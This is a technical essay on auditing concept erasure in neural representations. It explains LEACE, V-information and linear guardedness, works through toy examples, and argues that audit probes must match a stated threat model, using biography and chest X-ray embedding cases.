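# Matching the test adversary to the threat model in concept-erasure audits

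## What a concept-erasure audit tests

Concept erasure is a family of techniques for editing a neural network's internal representations so that nobody can infer a chosen attribute, such as a person's gender, from them. Developers use it to keep a protected attribute out of automated decisions, and data holders can apply it before they share material derived from medical images. Researchers also use it to find out what a network relies on, by removing an attribute and observing how the network's behaviour changes. An audit checks whether the edit worked. Usually the auditor trains a new classifier to predict the attribute from the edited representations, and reports success if the classifier does no better than guessing.

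An audit's finding that a concept has been erased holds only for the kind of classifier the auditor trained. A simple classifier may find no trace of the attribute even when a slightly more expressive one recovers it from the same representations every time.

### Gender in biographies

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short biographies from a public crawl of the web, covering 28 occupations. They trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the text after the opening sentence, a task similar to what a recruiting tool does. One classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier identified correctly, so a recruiter who relied on it would have worsened the existing imbalance.

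Deleting explicitly gendered words from a text can leave enough information to predict gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "mr" and "mrs", then trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text, on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. Accuracy was 65.5% for a classifier that used only which words occurred and 68.2% for a recurrent neural network that processed the text in order, compared with 50% for random guessing. Words such as "husband" and "women" still indicated gender, and so many others correlate with it that the team judged deleting them all infeasible.

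Concept erasure removes information from the numbers a model computes from a text, rather than from its words. Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers), called the input's representation at that layer. BERT, a language model common in erasure studies, can represent a whole biography as 768 numbers. The concept, written Z, is the attribute to remove, here gender. The task label, written W, is what the representation is meant to predict, here profession. An eraser is a function that takes a representation and returns an altered one, ideally with the concept gone and everything else intact. A probe is a classifier that the auditor trains to predict Z from representations, here the altered ones.

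Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, ran this procedure on the biographies. They took vectors from BERT's last layer, applied their eraser and trained logistic regression probes to recover gender. Logistic regression is a linear method that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, using learned weights, and converts it into a probability. The probes' accuracy fell to chance. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use a harsher test on the same biographies. They train several nonlinear classifiers, measure leakage as the highest accuracy any of them reaches, and compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender. They write that none of the linear erasers, including LEACE, is robust against nonlinear adversaries. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled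 Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, describe the field in the same way.

Perfect erasure in the first paper is consistent with failure in the later ones, because "erased" is relative to a reader and the papers use different readers. Comparing their results requires a measure of information that specifies the reader.

### Information that a given reader can use

Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses intercepted encrypted messages to illustrate the problem. The messages have high mutual information with the sender's plans because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but an actual interceptor learns almost nothing.

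Their alternative, predictive V-information, starts by fixing a "predictive family" V, the set of prediction rules that the reader may use. V might contain all linear classifiers, or all networks of a certain size. It must satisfy one technical condition, called "optional ignorance". If a rule in V can produce a guess, V must also contain a rule that produces that guess for every input, so the reader can always disregard the data.

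Suppose a rule q assigns the probability q(z | x) to the value z after seeing the vector x. The cost of a prediction is −log q for the value that turns out to be true, a penalty known as cross-entropy. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average cost that any rule in V can reach:

Hᵥ(Z | X) = inf over q in V of E[−log q(Z | X)]

Write Hᵥ(Z) for the same quantity when the reader sees no vector at all. The V-information is the difference:

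Iᵥ(X → Z) = Hᵥ(Z) − Hᵥ(Z | X)

V-information is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. If half the people in the data are women, the best rule for predicting gender without the representation has an average log loss of 1 bit, and a rule that always gives the true gender a probability of 1 has a loss of 0. The V-information about gender therefore lies between 0 and 1 bit. When V contains every possible rule, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information.

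Guardedness is what an eraser tries to achieve. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, define it using V-information. An eraser guards the representation against Z, up to a tolerance ε, if the remaining V-information is below ε. Belrose and colleagues use a slightly more general definition. They fix a class of loss functions as well as the family V, and call Z guarded if, under every loss in the class, no rule in V does better on average than the best constant guess. If cross-entropy is the only loss, this is equivalent to zero V-information.

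Both versions of the definition include the adversary, as the family V of rules it can use, so calling a set of vectors guarded has no definite meaning until V is specified. A guarantee for one family also holds for any smaller family within it, because taking rules away cannot help the adversary. The guarantee may not hold for a larger family. For example, a network with one more layer may still recover a concept that is guarded against linear classifiers.

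The definition also limits what a single probe can establish. V-information concerns the best rule in the family, while a probe is the rule that one training run found. A probe that predicts Z well on new data shows that the family can do so, but a probe that fails may only reflect a bad training run. Ruling out every other rule in the family requires a theorem, and one exists for linear rules.

### Equal means

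Linear guardedness is guardedness against all linear predictors under all convex losses. A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their penalties. Cross-entropy and squared error are convex in the linear score. Counting mistakes is not, so the definition does not cover it.

Belrose and colleagues proved that a representation linearly guards Z if and only if every concept group has the same mean vector. For gender, this means that the average vector for women equals the average vector for men. Equivalently, every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with Z.

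One direction needs only Jensen's inequality, which states that for a convex function the average of the outputs is at least the output at the average. Take any linear score s(x) = w·x + b and any convex loss L(s, z), and let μ be the mean vector that the groups share. Splitting the expected loss by group gives

E[L(s(X), Z)] = Σ P(Z = z) · E[L(w·X + b, z) | Z = z]

Within each group z is fixed, so Jensen's inequality applies to the score:

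E[L(w·X + b, z) | Z = z] ≥ L(w·E[X | Z = z] + b, z) = L(w·μ + b, z)

In the last step, w·μ + b is the same for everyone because the means are equal, so the right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess. No linear score can therefore have a lower loss than the best constant guess.

The proof of the converse uses cross-entropy loss. Suppose no linear predictor has a lower loss than the best constant guess. Then changing the weights slightly from zero cannot lower the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights must be zero at that point. Belrose and colleagues show that this derivative equals the difference between the group means multiplied by a factor that is never zero, so the means must be equal.

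### How LEACE equalises the means

Many edits would make the means equal. Replacing every vector with zeros is one, and it would destroy the information about profession as well. As Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, point out, the zero-covariance condition fixes which directions an eraser must remove but leaves open where the points land afterwards. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, uses that freedom to move the vectors as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. Among erasers that combine a matrix multiplication with a shift, the optimum has a closed form:

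r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

In this formula, W is the whitening matrix (the inverse square root of the representations' covariance matrix), not the task label. W⁺ undoes the whitening, and μ is the overall mean. The formula first subtracts μ from x and whitens the result, so that the data vary equally in all directions and their coordinates are uncorrelated. P then projects the whitened vector onto the directions in which the whitened data covary with Z. A concept with two values has at most one such direction. Finally, W⁺ returns this component to the original scale, and the formula subtracts it from x.

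Whitening matters because coordinates carry information about one another, as a small example in the LEACE paper shows. The first coordinate is +1 or −1 at random, Z is independently +1 or −1, and the second coordinate is their sum. Only the second coordinate contains information about Z. Setting it to zero removes Z and moves the points by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE instead replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first. This also removes Z, but the mean squared distance is only 1 because the first coordinate predicts part of the second.

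In this example, LEACE removes all information about Z. It maps the points (1, 2) and (1, 0), which had different values of Z, to (1, 1), so no classifier of any kind can tell them apart. The theorem does not guarantee this in general.

The guarantee also does not extend to people outside the data. The auditor estimates the means and covariances from a sample, and He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that guardedness holds on that sample but not automatically on unseen data. Guardedness can fail even on the same data if they are grouped differently. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) fitted LEACE to individual chest X-rays, then trained their probes on one averaged vector per patient. They reported that erasure removed most, but not all, of the linearly readable demographic information. The mismatch probably contributed, because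 patients differ in how many X-rays they have, so demographic groups with equal means across images can have unequal means across patients.

### Four clusters and three verdicts

An example small enough to check by hand shows how adversaries differ. A quarter of the population lies at each of four points in the plane: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Z is 1 when the two coordinates have the same sign and 0 when their signs differ. Ravfogel and colleagues draw a similar picture, with one cluster in each quadrant, to show how a classifier with several output classes can undo linear erasure.

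The group with Z = 1 has mean ½(1, 1) + ½(−1, −1) = (0, 0), and the group with Z = 0 has mean ½(1, −1) + ½(−1, 1) = (0, 0). The means are equal, so the clusters are linearly guarded. With no covariance to remove, LEACE would return every point unchanged, so we can treat the clusters as its output.

**A fitted logistic probe scores 50%.** By the theorem, no choice of weights beats a constant guess, so the best logistic regression sets both weights to zero and gives everyone a probability of one half. Its cross-entropy is one full bit, and the V-information for this family is exactly 0. Many audits instead report the AUROC, which is the probability that a score ranks a random person with Z = 1 above a random person with Z = 0, with ties counting half. A constant score gets 0.5. He et al. observe that, by construction, a logistic probe fitted to its optimum gets this value on the data used to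 fit LEACE. Reporting it therefore confirms that the eraser ran correctly but provides no information about new data.

With a thresholded linear rule, the reader guesses Z = 1 on one side of a line and Z = 0 on the other, and can be right at most 75% of the time. The rule "guess Z = 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1" reaches 75% because it labels every cluster correctly except the one at (−1, −1). No line can get all four right, because a score w·x + b would have to be positive at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative at the other two points. The scores in each pair add up to 2b, so 2b would have to be both positive and negative.

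The 75% rule is consistent with the theorem because accuracy is not a convex loss. The score x₁ + x₂ averages zero in both groups, but it is 2 or −2 for people with Z = 1 and always 0 for the others. A threshold can exploit that difference in spread, but a logistic regression can't, because lowering its loss at (1, 1) raises its loss at (−1, −1) by at least as much. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that low V-information does not by itself imply poor accuracy, and they define a separate, accuracy-based form of guardedness. The four clusters satisfy the V-information criterion perfectly but miss the accuracy-based one by 25 percentage points.

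The AUROC doesn't reveal the problem here either. Every linear score of these clusters is distributed symmetrically around zero in both groups, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, even for the score used in the 75% rule.

A threshold on a score can classify almost 100% of people correctly even when both groups have the same mean score. Suppose that everyone with Z = 0 scores 0, while 99% of those with Z = 1 score 1 and the other 1% score −99. Both groups average zero, so a logistic probe fitted to this score returns a constant. But if the groups are the same size, a threshold at 0.5 classifies 99.5% of people correctly, and the raw score has an AUROC of 0.99.

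**A network with one hidden layer recovers Z with 100% accuracy.** Two hidden units are enough for the four clusters. The first computes the larger of 0 and x₁ + x₂, and the second computes the larger of 0 and −x₁ − x₂. Their sum is 2 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and 0 at the other two points, so a threshold at 1 separates the two values of Z. The V-information for this family is therefore the full bit.

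Multiplying the two coordinates has the same effect. The product x₁x₂ is 1 when Z = 1 and −1 when Z = 0, so a linear reader can recover Z from the product even though it could learn nothing about Z from the original vectors. Xu and colleagues regard it as a general feature of V-information that computation can create usable information, which is impossible under Shannon's measure. This is one reason to ask what happens to a vector after erasure, since the network's remaining layers might make the concept usable again. Belrose and colleagues respond to this concern by applying LEACE at every layer.

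Whether real representations resemble the four clusters is an empirical question. Belrose and colleagues cite interpretability research finding that networks tend to encode features in linear subspaces, and they infer that fundamentally nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary. Results on the biographies give reason to doubt this. With BERT's weights frozen, the best of the earlier erasers that Akbari and colleagues compared still let a nonlinear classifier predict gender about 8 percentage points above chance, though its accuracy was far below the 100% in the toy example.

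The scores of 50%, 75% and 100% are all correct for the same four clusters. A recipient who fits a logistic regression will get 50%, one who picks a cut-off to maximise correct guesses will get 75%, and one who trains a small network can reach 100%. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that anyone who seeks guardedness should consider the specific adversary. An auditor should therefore establish who will use the vectors, and what they will be able to do with them, before choosing a probe.

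## Stating who might exploit what remains

An audit begins with a threat model, a written statement of what the adversary can observe, what prior information it has, what it can train and what its goal is. The adversary may be an attacker, who sets out to infer the concept. It may also be a non-hostile component, such as a classifier that performs its usual task with whatever information the eraser left behind, or the later layers of the network itself.

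Under the European Data Protection Board's consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), an organisation that anonymises data should likewise first decide who should be unable to identify people from it. The same file may identify people to one recipient but not to another.

He and colleagues describe a case that needs such a statement. A hospital runs chest X-rays through an encoder, a network that turns each image into a vector called an embedding. It applies an eraser to the embeddings and shares them with other sites, which train classifiers to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Pneumothorax is the task label W, and the concept Z is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past invasive treatment.

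### What to write down

A description of who might exploit what remains starts with their access. Some adversaries see only a classifier's outputs, and some see the vectors. Others have the network's weights and can compute a representation at any layer for any image they have. Access also includes unplanned routes. The EDPB lists rogue employees, investigative journalists and cybercriminals among the possible adversaries, and it takes into account skills that a recipient could hire.

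The models an adversary can train determine the predictive family. A fixed head is a downstream classifier that keeps its pre-erasure weights, so it involves no new training. A research partner could fit a logistic regression or just as well a neural network. The EDPB notes that most documented re-identification techniques need few resources and expects AI agents to reduce those needs further. An auditor who limits a human attacker to linear probes therefore needs a justification other than limited resources.

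An attacker also needs concept labels to train a probe. As *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out, the attacker must obtain the sensitive attribute for some people in the release and match it to their vectors. At the hospital, a participating site could look up tube status in its own patients' records, train a probe on their erased embeddings and apply it to everyone else's. The threat model should state how many labels the attacker has, because a probe trained on the hospital's whole archive may do far better than one trained on fifty patients.

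An attacker may know more about a person than the vector, most importantly the task label. He et al. distinguish an attacker who sees only the vector from one who also knows the diagnosis and can compare patients who share it. Audits commonly test only the vectors, which understates the threat when the release includes diagnoses.

Attackers also differ in what they want. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) separates three goals for someone who obtains embeddings of brain scans. Linkage establishes that two embeddings come from the same patient. Re-identification uses reference scans from known people to identify that patient. Attribute inference predicts a withheld fact, such as the patient's sex. Of the three, a concept eraser is designed to block only attribute inference. The EDPB cautions against dismissing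 an adversary for lack of motivation, because motivation is hard to assess and can change. People can also identify someone by accident.

The last entry, the result that would count as harm, needs a baseline. Pneumothorax patients often have chest tubes, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can guess tube status fairly well without an embedding. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) call this fundamental leakage, meaning that whoever learns the task label also learns whatever it implies. The harm to measure is what the embedding reveals beyond what the diagnosis implies. Averages can hide some of this harm, because for the EDPB an attack can succeed by exposing a single person in a large dataset, provided the attacker can tell which guess is right.

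### Assume that the attacker knows the eraser

Security researchers follow Kerckhoffs's principle. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) states it as the rule that a system should remain secure even if all information about it is public. The code is often public, and attackers may infer the rest or break in to get it.

Defences tested without this assumption have a poor record. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a single machine-learning conference. Seven had only made the attacker's search harder, and attacks tailored to them succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues got the same result with thirteen more. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) tests a defence against an attack that detects whether data belonged to a training set. Removing selected tokens reduced the attack's AUROC to 0.548, close to chance,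 but it was 0.694 when the attacker took the defence into account and switched to another statistic.

The defence in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) is a closer parallel to concept erasure, because it is a deterministic transformation with a public rule. The attack uses a chip's power consumption to classify the images the chip is processing. At the defence's strongest setting, one attack model trained on untransformed data had an accuracy of 45.5%. Applying the same transformation to the training data raised its accuracy to 56.5%.

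LEACE is a deterministic transformation with a published formula, so an auditor testing against an attacker should train the probe on erased vectors. A probe trained on the original vectors and applied to the erased ones shows only how a fixed classifier head behaves, not what an attacker who can retrain could do.

Knowing the eraser can also make up for a shortage of labels. An attacker who has both the encoder and the fitted eraser can run their own labelled X-rays through them and train on the results.

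### Five adversaries and their tests

| Adversary | Access | Goal | Matching test | Test often used in its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed head | Erased vectors, read with weights from before erasure | Predict W as before | Run that same head on erased vectors and compare its outputs across concept groups | A new linear probe for Z |
| Retrained classifier | Erased vectors and labels for W | Predict W as well as possible | Refit the classifier, then measure what its predictions reveal about Z | A linear probe for Z on the vectors |
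| Nonlinear attacker | Erased vectors, Z for some people, perhaps W | Infer Z for everyone else | Several tuned nonlinear probes, scored on new people, and within each value of W if the attacker knows it | One linear probe, scored on the data used to fit the eraser |
| Fine-tuner | The model's weights and some training data | Recover the concept, or adapt the model to another task | Fine-tune with a stated budget of data and steps, then measure Z again | Any probe on the unmodified model's vectors |
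| Later layers | The erased vector, inside the running network | Compute the network's usual output | Run the remaining layers and look for Z in them and in the output | A probe at the edited layer |

The fixed head and the retrained classifier need separate tests, even if they have the same architecture. Holstege and colleagues prove that two linear erasers that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions after a linear classifier is refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). If the last layer is frozen instead, the predictions usually differ. A probe for Z is also a poor substitute for testing a retrained classifier, because the predictions of a classifier with several output classes can reveal a linearly guarded concept, as Ravfogel and colleagues show.

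Probing one layer of an unmodified model reveals little about what a fine-tuner could recover. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) reports that a small language model regained the concept of location names when it was retrained after the neurons that encoded that concept were removed. The later layers are a separate problem because they can compute things that a simple probe cannot. According to the *LEACE* paper, guardedness keeps a network from using a concept only if the predictive family is "expressive enough relative to" the network.

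### Tests that are too weak or too strong

If the test adversary is weaker than the real one, the audit can give a false pass. The four clusters pass an audit that uses a logistic probe, although a small neural network recovers Z every time. A probe from the right family can also give a false pass if the auditor trains it badly. Akbari and colleagues attribute earlier failures of nonlinear adversaries mainly to the difficulty of training them, because the sensitive information was still in the vectors.

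A test adversary that is too strong causes a false alarm, which may lead the developer to erase more than necessary. Suppose a company uses erased vectors only inside a closed system, as input to a single fixed linear head. A neural probe might recover gender from the vectors even though the head's outputs do not depend on it. Removing the remaining gender information could damage the vectors without changing what anyone learns about gender.

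Auditors also raise false alarms when they count permitted inferences as leakage. Stadler and colleagues follow the usual security practice of assuming a Bayes-optimal adversary, who makes the best possible guess from the available data. They prove that if every task label is somewhat uncertain, any representation useful for the task also lets this adversary infer some other attribute. A useful release therefore cannot hide everything, and they call that goal unnecessarily restrictive because users must reveal at least the task label.

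An audit of one named concept can have the same flaw. If it requires that nobody can guess tube status better than the base rate, any release that conveys the diagnosis will fail, because the diagnosis itself helps predict tube status. Erasing enough to pass can make the diagnosis harder to detect. In He and colleagues' chest X-rays, LEACE lowered a linear pneumothorax classifier's AUROC from 0.907 to 0.731, largely to block inferences that the diagnosis already permits.

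According to the EDPB's draft, an assessment tailored to each recipient may wrongly declare data anonymous because the assessor overlooked something a recipient can do. Ignoring the differences between recipients is simpler and safer, but may treat anonymous data as personal. The draft suggests combining the two approaches by first asking whether re-identification is possible in theory, and considering individual recipients only if it is.

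### Why no single test is the strongest

That shortcut would suit concept erasure if one test covered every adversary. The natural candidate is full statistical independence, meaning the vectors have exactly the same distribution for every value of Z. Someone who sees only the vector can then predict Z no better than by guessing, however much computing power they have.

Even when published data is fully independent of Z, someone with further knowledge can sometimes use it to recover Z. In a variation on the four clusters, Z is again 1 when the two coordinates have the same sign, but the data holder publishes only the second coordinate. Each value of that coordinate occurs equally often with Z = 1 and Z = 0, so the published number is independent of Z. Someone who also knows W, the sign of the first coordinate, can compare the two signs and get Z right every time. He et al. give an equivalent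 example with random bits.

Someone who has the network's weights and a person's original data can also defeat the erasure by computing both coordinates and skipping the step that discards the first. Sharma and Khattar (2026), in *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure*, make the general point that a guarantee about a model's current vectors does not cover a released model with editable weights, where an attacker could delete a separate eraser.

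A test that gives the attacker the task label does not cover every attacker either. An embedding that contained only the diagnosis would reveal nothing about chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, so it would pass a test within diagnoses. But someone who did not know the diagnosis could use the embedding to guess much better who has a tube.

Even a fixed head, which cannot learn, may cause harm that a fitted probe misses. On the original four clusters, where a logistic probe cannot detect Z, a fixed head that accepts everyone with x₁ + x₂ > 1 would accept half the people with Z = 1 and nobody with Z = 0. Nonlinear attackers also cannot always be ranked by strength, because an eraser that defeats one family of classifiers can fail against a second family that does not contain the first.

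The ranking of releases also changes with the attacker's goal. Bajar and colleagues compared five models' embeddings of brain scans from 150 people. With AnatCL, an embedding's closest match came from the same patient 92% of the time, the highest rate of the five, but a classifier predicted sex with a balanced accuracy of only 68%, the lowest. With SAM-Med3D, the figures were 14% and 86%. A hospital would therefore prefer SAM-Med3D if it wanted to limit linkage between a patient's scans, but AnatCL if it wanted to hide sex.

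An audit therefore has to report a result for each adversary in its threat model. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) does this for a linear probe, linear probes fitted separately within each task class, and a nonlinear probe. It presents its main results as a comparison at matched linear leakage and does not claim complete removal.

### A hospital shares embeddings, then the model

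Suppose the hospital trained its own encoder and at first shares only erased embeddings and diagnoses. The main attacker is a participating site that knows tube status for its own patients and wants it for others. This site knows the diagnoses and can train any classifier, so the matching test is to train nonlinear probes on some patients and score them on others with the same diagnosis. Even if a linear probe scores at chance, a nonlinear classifier could still recover tube status.

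Honest recipients will train pneumothorax classifiers, so the hospital should also train one and check what can be inferred from its predictions. It needs a fixed-head test only if a recipient plans to use an existing classifier. The hospital can ignore the network's later layers because the shared vectors no longer pass through them, and it can ignore fine-tuning because recipients do not have the encoder.

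A year later the hospital releases the encoder, with the eraser built in as its last step. Recipients can now change the weights or remove the eraser, so the audit needs to include a fine-tuning test. If they use the encoder inside a larger network, the audit also needs to test the layers that follow it.

The harm changes too. A recipient who runs the encoder on an X-ray can see the tube in the image, so hiding it from that person achieves little. The hospital may instead want to know whether the model relies on the tube to diagnose pneumothorax, a shortcut researchers have documented in such classifiers.

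The release also weakens the protection of the previous year's embeddings. Recipients can now turn each labelled X-ray they have into a labelled training vector, and can try to link their own patients' scans to the old embeddings. The hospital should repeat the original attack with more labels and add a linkage test. It cannot rely on recalling vectors that others have already copied, so it has good reason to follow the EDPB's advice and build in a safety margin for what recipients may be able to do later.

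## Testing a downstream classifier whose weights are fixed

A developer whose classifier treats men and women differently can place an eraser in front of it without changing its weights. The classifier's decisions may still differ by gender. The auditor can measure this harm directly by running the classifier with the eraser in place, without using a probe.

### Running the test

1. Fit the eraser on one set of people and keep a second set for the audit. The auditor needs to know Z for everyone in the second set, and preferably W as well.
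2. Run the head on the second set's original vectors, using the cut-off that applies in deployment.
3. Run the same head, with the same cut-off, on the erased vectors.
4. Run it again on vectors from which the auditor has erased a random direction instead of the concept. Repeat this for many random directions.
5. For each run, compare the head's decisions across concept groups and record its accuracy.

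Accuracy matters because a classifier that rejects everyone treats all groups alike. An eraser that ruins the vectors can therefore appear to have made the classifier fair.

The simplest test compares the groups' acceptance rates. If the auditor knows W, they can also compare true positive rates (TPRs), the share of qualified people in each group whom the head accepts. For the surgeons in the biographies, the TPR gap was 16.5 percentage points. The *LEACE* paper summarises the gaps across many occupations by taking their root mean square.

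Small samples produce gaps by chance. With 200 people in each group and acceptance rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is 5 percentage points. The problem is worse in the summary over occupations, which squares the gaps, so chance gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out.

### Equal average scores, unequal decisions

A linear head computes a score, w·x + b, and accepts everyone whose score exceeds the cut-off. A group's average score is w·m + b, where m is the group's mean vector, so if an eraser makes the group means equal, every linear head gives the groups equal average scores. This property, called score parity, holds for any weights, so it covers a head trained before the erasure. Belrose and colleagues also prove the converse in *LEACE*: if every linear score has the same average in each group, the group means are equal.

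LEACE also adds a constant that keeps the overall mean vector unchanged, so each group's average score becomes the head's previous overall average. Some other erasers omit this constant. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), an earlier method, only projects the vectors, so if the data are not centred on zero, it can shift everyone's score relative to a cut-off the developer chose for the original vectors.

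Linear guardedness does not guarantee decision parity, meaning equal acceptance rates. The term "statistical parity" can mislead here, because the *LEACE* paper uses it for equal average scores, while fairness researchers commonly use it for equal acceptance rates.

The four clusters show the difference. LEACE leaves them unchanged, and each linear head below gives both groups an average score of zero before applying its cut-off.

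| Rule for accepting | Accepted, Z = 1 | Accepted, Z = 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| x₁ + x₂ > −1 | 50% | 100% | 50 points |

The head that uses only the first coordinate accepts half of each group, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1). For the head that uses the sum of the coordinates, moving the cut-off from 1 to −1 reverses which group benefits but doesn't change the size of the gap. When two groups have the same average score but different spreads, a high cut-off tends to favour the group with the wider spread and a low one the other group. An auditor who tests the head at a convenient cut-off instead of the deployed one can therefore get even the direction of the bias wrong.

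Score parity can also fail before any cut-off is applied, if the head converts its score into a probability. Suppose a logistic head applies the standard sigmoid to x₁ + x₂ − 1. People with Z = 1 receive probabilities of 0.731 and 0.047, which average 0.389, while everyone with Z = 0 receives 0.269. Because the sigmoid is nonlinear, two groups with the same average input can have different average outputs.

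### A limit on the gap

Although equal means cannot guarantee equal acceptance rates, a different measurement can limit the gap. Ravfogel and colleagues define the L1 independence gap by taking the difference between the groups' rates for each possible decision, ignoring its sign, and adding up the differences:

gap = Σ over decisions y of |P(Ŷ = y | Z = 1) − P(Ŷ = y | Z = 0)|

They prove that this gap is at most 4ε when the head is linear with two possible decisions, the two concept groups are equally large, and no linear rule can predict Z with an accuracy more than ε above that of a constant guess.

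The proof treats the head itself as an adversary. Suppose it accepts a share p of the people with Z = 1 and a smaller share q of those with Z = 0. The rejection rates differ by the same amount as the acceptance rates, so the L1 gap is 2(p − q). Now let an adversary guess Z = 1 for everyone the head accepts and Z = 0 for everyone else. With equal groups, the guess is right with probability

½p + ½(1 − q) = ½ + ½(p − q)

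The adversary's accuracy therefore exceeds that of a coin toss by ½(p − q), a quarter of the L1 gap. The best linear rule must do at least as well, because the adversary's rule is linear. If the head favours the other group, the adversary reverses its guesses, and the reversed rule is also linear.

The four clusters meet this bound exactly. For the head with x₁ + x₂ > 1, the acceptance rates differ by 0.5 and so do the rejection rates, so the L1 gap is 1.0. The best linear rule predicts Z with 75% accuracy, a gain of 0.25. Four times that gain is also 1.0, so no multiplier smaller than four would work in general.

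For a two-way decision, the bound limits the difference in acceptance rates to twice the best linear adversary's gain over chance. For example, if no linear rule predicts gender with more than 53% accuracy in a balanced population, any linear head's acceptance rates for men and women will differ by at most 6 percentage points, whatever its weights or cut-off. This is useful when a developer plans to attach several existing heads to the same vectors, or expects to change the cut-off later.

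However, the 53% has to be the accuracy of the best linear rule, and an ordinary logistic probe may not find that rule. An auditor who put the logistic probe's gain of zero on the four clusters into the formula would conclude that no linear head could have a gap, when one of them has the largest gap the theorem allows. Running the deployed head avoids this problem because it measures that head's gap without searching for the best rule.

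The requirement for equal-sized groups also matters. If the four points stay the same but only 10% of people have Z = 1, divided equally between their two clusters, the group means are still equal. A constant guess is now right 90% of the time and the best linear rule 95%, so the rule's gain is only 0.05. The formula would limit the L1 gap to 0.2, but the head with x₁ + x₂ > 1 still has a gap of 1.0. Weighting the groups equally when measuring accuracy restores the guarantee. The groups need to be balanced only overall, and Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the result holds however unevenly the concept is distributed within each task label.

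The bound does not cover TPR gaps. Suppose everyone except the people at (−1, −1) is qualified, and the head accepts people with x₁ > 0. It is right for three of the four clusters and accepts half of each group, so its L1 gap is zero. But its TPR is 100% for Z = 1, where all the qualified people are at (1, 1), and 50% for Z = 0, where it accepts the qualified people at (1, −1) and rejects those at (−1, 1). An auditor who compared only acceptance rates would miss this difference.

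The bound also does not cover a head with more than two possible decisions, because someone could choose labels for it that leak the concept.

### Why the choice of eraser matters to a fixed head

Two linear erasers can remove the same information and still lead a fixed head to different decisions. Linear guardedness constrains only an eraser's kernel (the set of directions it maps to zero), not its range (the space its outputs lie in).

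LEACE chooses the range that moves the vectors least. Holstege and colleagues introduced an eraser, called SPLICE in the June 2025 version of their paper and SPLINCE in the published one, that chooses the range that moves the vectors least while exactly preserving their covariance with the task label. This requires the concept and the task label to covary with the vectors in different directions, since no eraser can both delete a direction and preserve it.

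The theorem from Holstege and colleagues, that the range stops mattering after unregularised refitting, has a short proof. Let A and B be two projections with the same kernel. Applying A a second time changes nothing, so A maps x − Ax to zero. That difference therefore lies in the shared kernel, and B maps it to zero too, which gives Bx = B(Ax). By the same argument, Ax = A(Bx). For any weights w,

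w·Ax = w·A(Bx) = (Aᵀw)·Bx

Any linear score computed from A's outputs can thus also be computed from B's outputs with different weights, and vice versa. If the classifier's weights can be fitted freely, the best fit therefore makes the same predictions in both cases.

A fixed head cannot change its weights to compensate. For a concept with two values, the kernel can be a single direction k, the difference between the group means. For centred data, every projection with that kernel subtracts some multiple of k from x. Call the multiple α(x). The head's score after erasure, leaving out the constant b, is then

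w·x − α(x)(w·k)

The erasers differ only in α(x), whose effect on the head depends on w·k. An auditor can compute w·k before erasing anything. If w·k is zero, the head already gave both groups the same average score, and none of these erasers will change the head's decisions, so any gap between the groups at its cut-off will remain.

In the small example from the LEACE paper, the coordinates are a and a + Z, where a and Z are each +1 or −1 at random. We add a task label W that is 1 only when a and Z are both +1. Before erasure, a head that accepts people whose second coordinate exceeds 1.5 is always right. LEACE, SPLINCE, and the method of setting the second coordinate to zero all have the same kernel and remove Z completely.

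| Eraser | Second coordinate afterwards | Whom the head accepts | Mean squared distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0 | Nobody | 2 |
| LEACE | a | Nobody | 1 |
| SPLINCE | 2a | Everyone with a = 1 | 2 |

After SPLINCE, the head accepts every qualified person and an equal number of unqualified ones. After either of the other two methods, it accepts none of the qualified people. All three methods leave equal acceptance rates for the two values of Z, so comparing those rates alone would not distinguish them. The ranking also depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5 instead of 1.5, the head would accept everyone with a = 1 after LEACE as well.

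Refitting the classifier by least squares removes the differences. In all three cases the vectors now contain only a, and the new classifier predicts W = 0.5 when a = 1 and W = 0 when a = −1.

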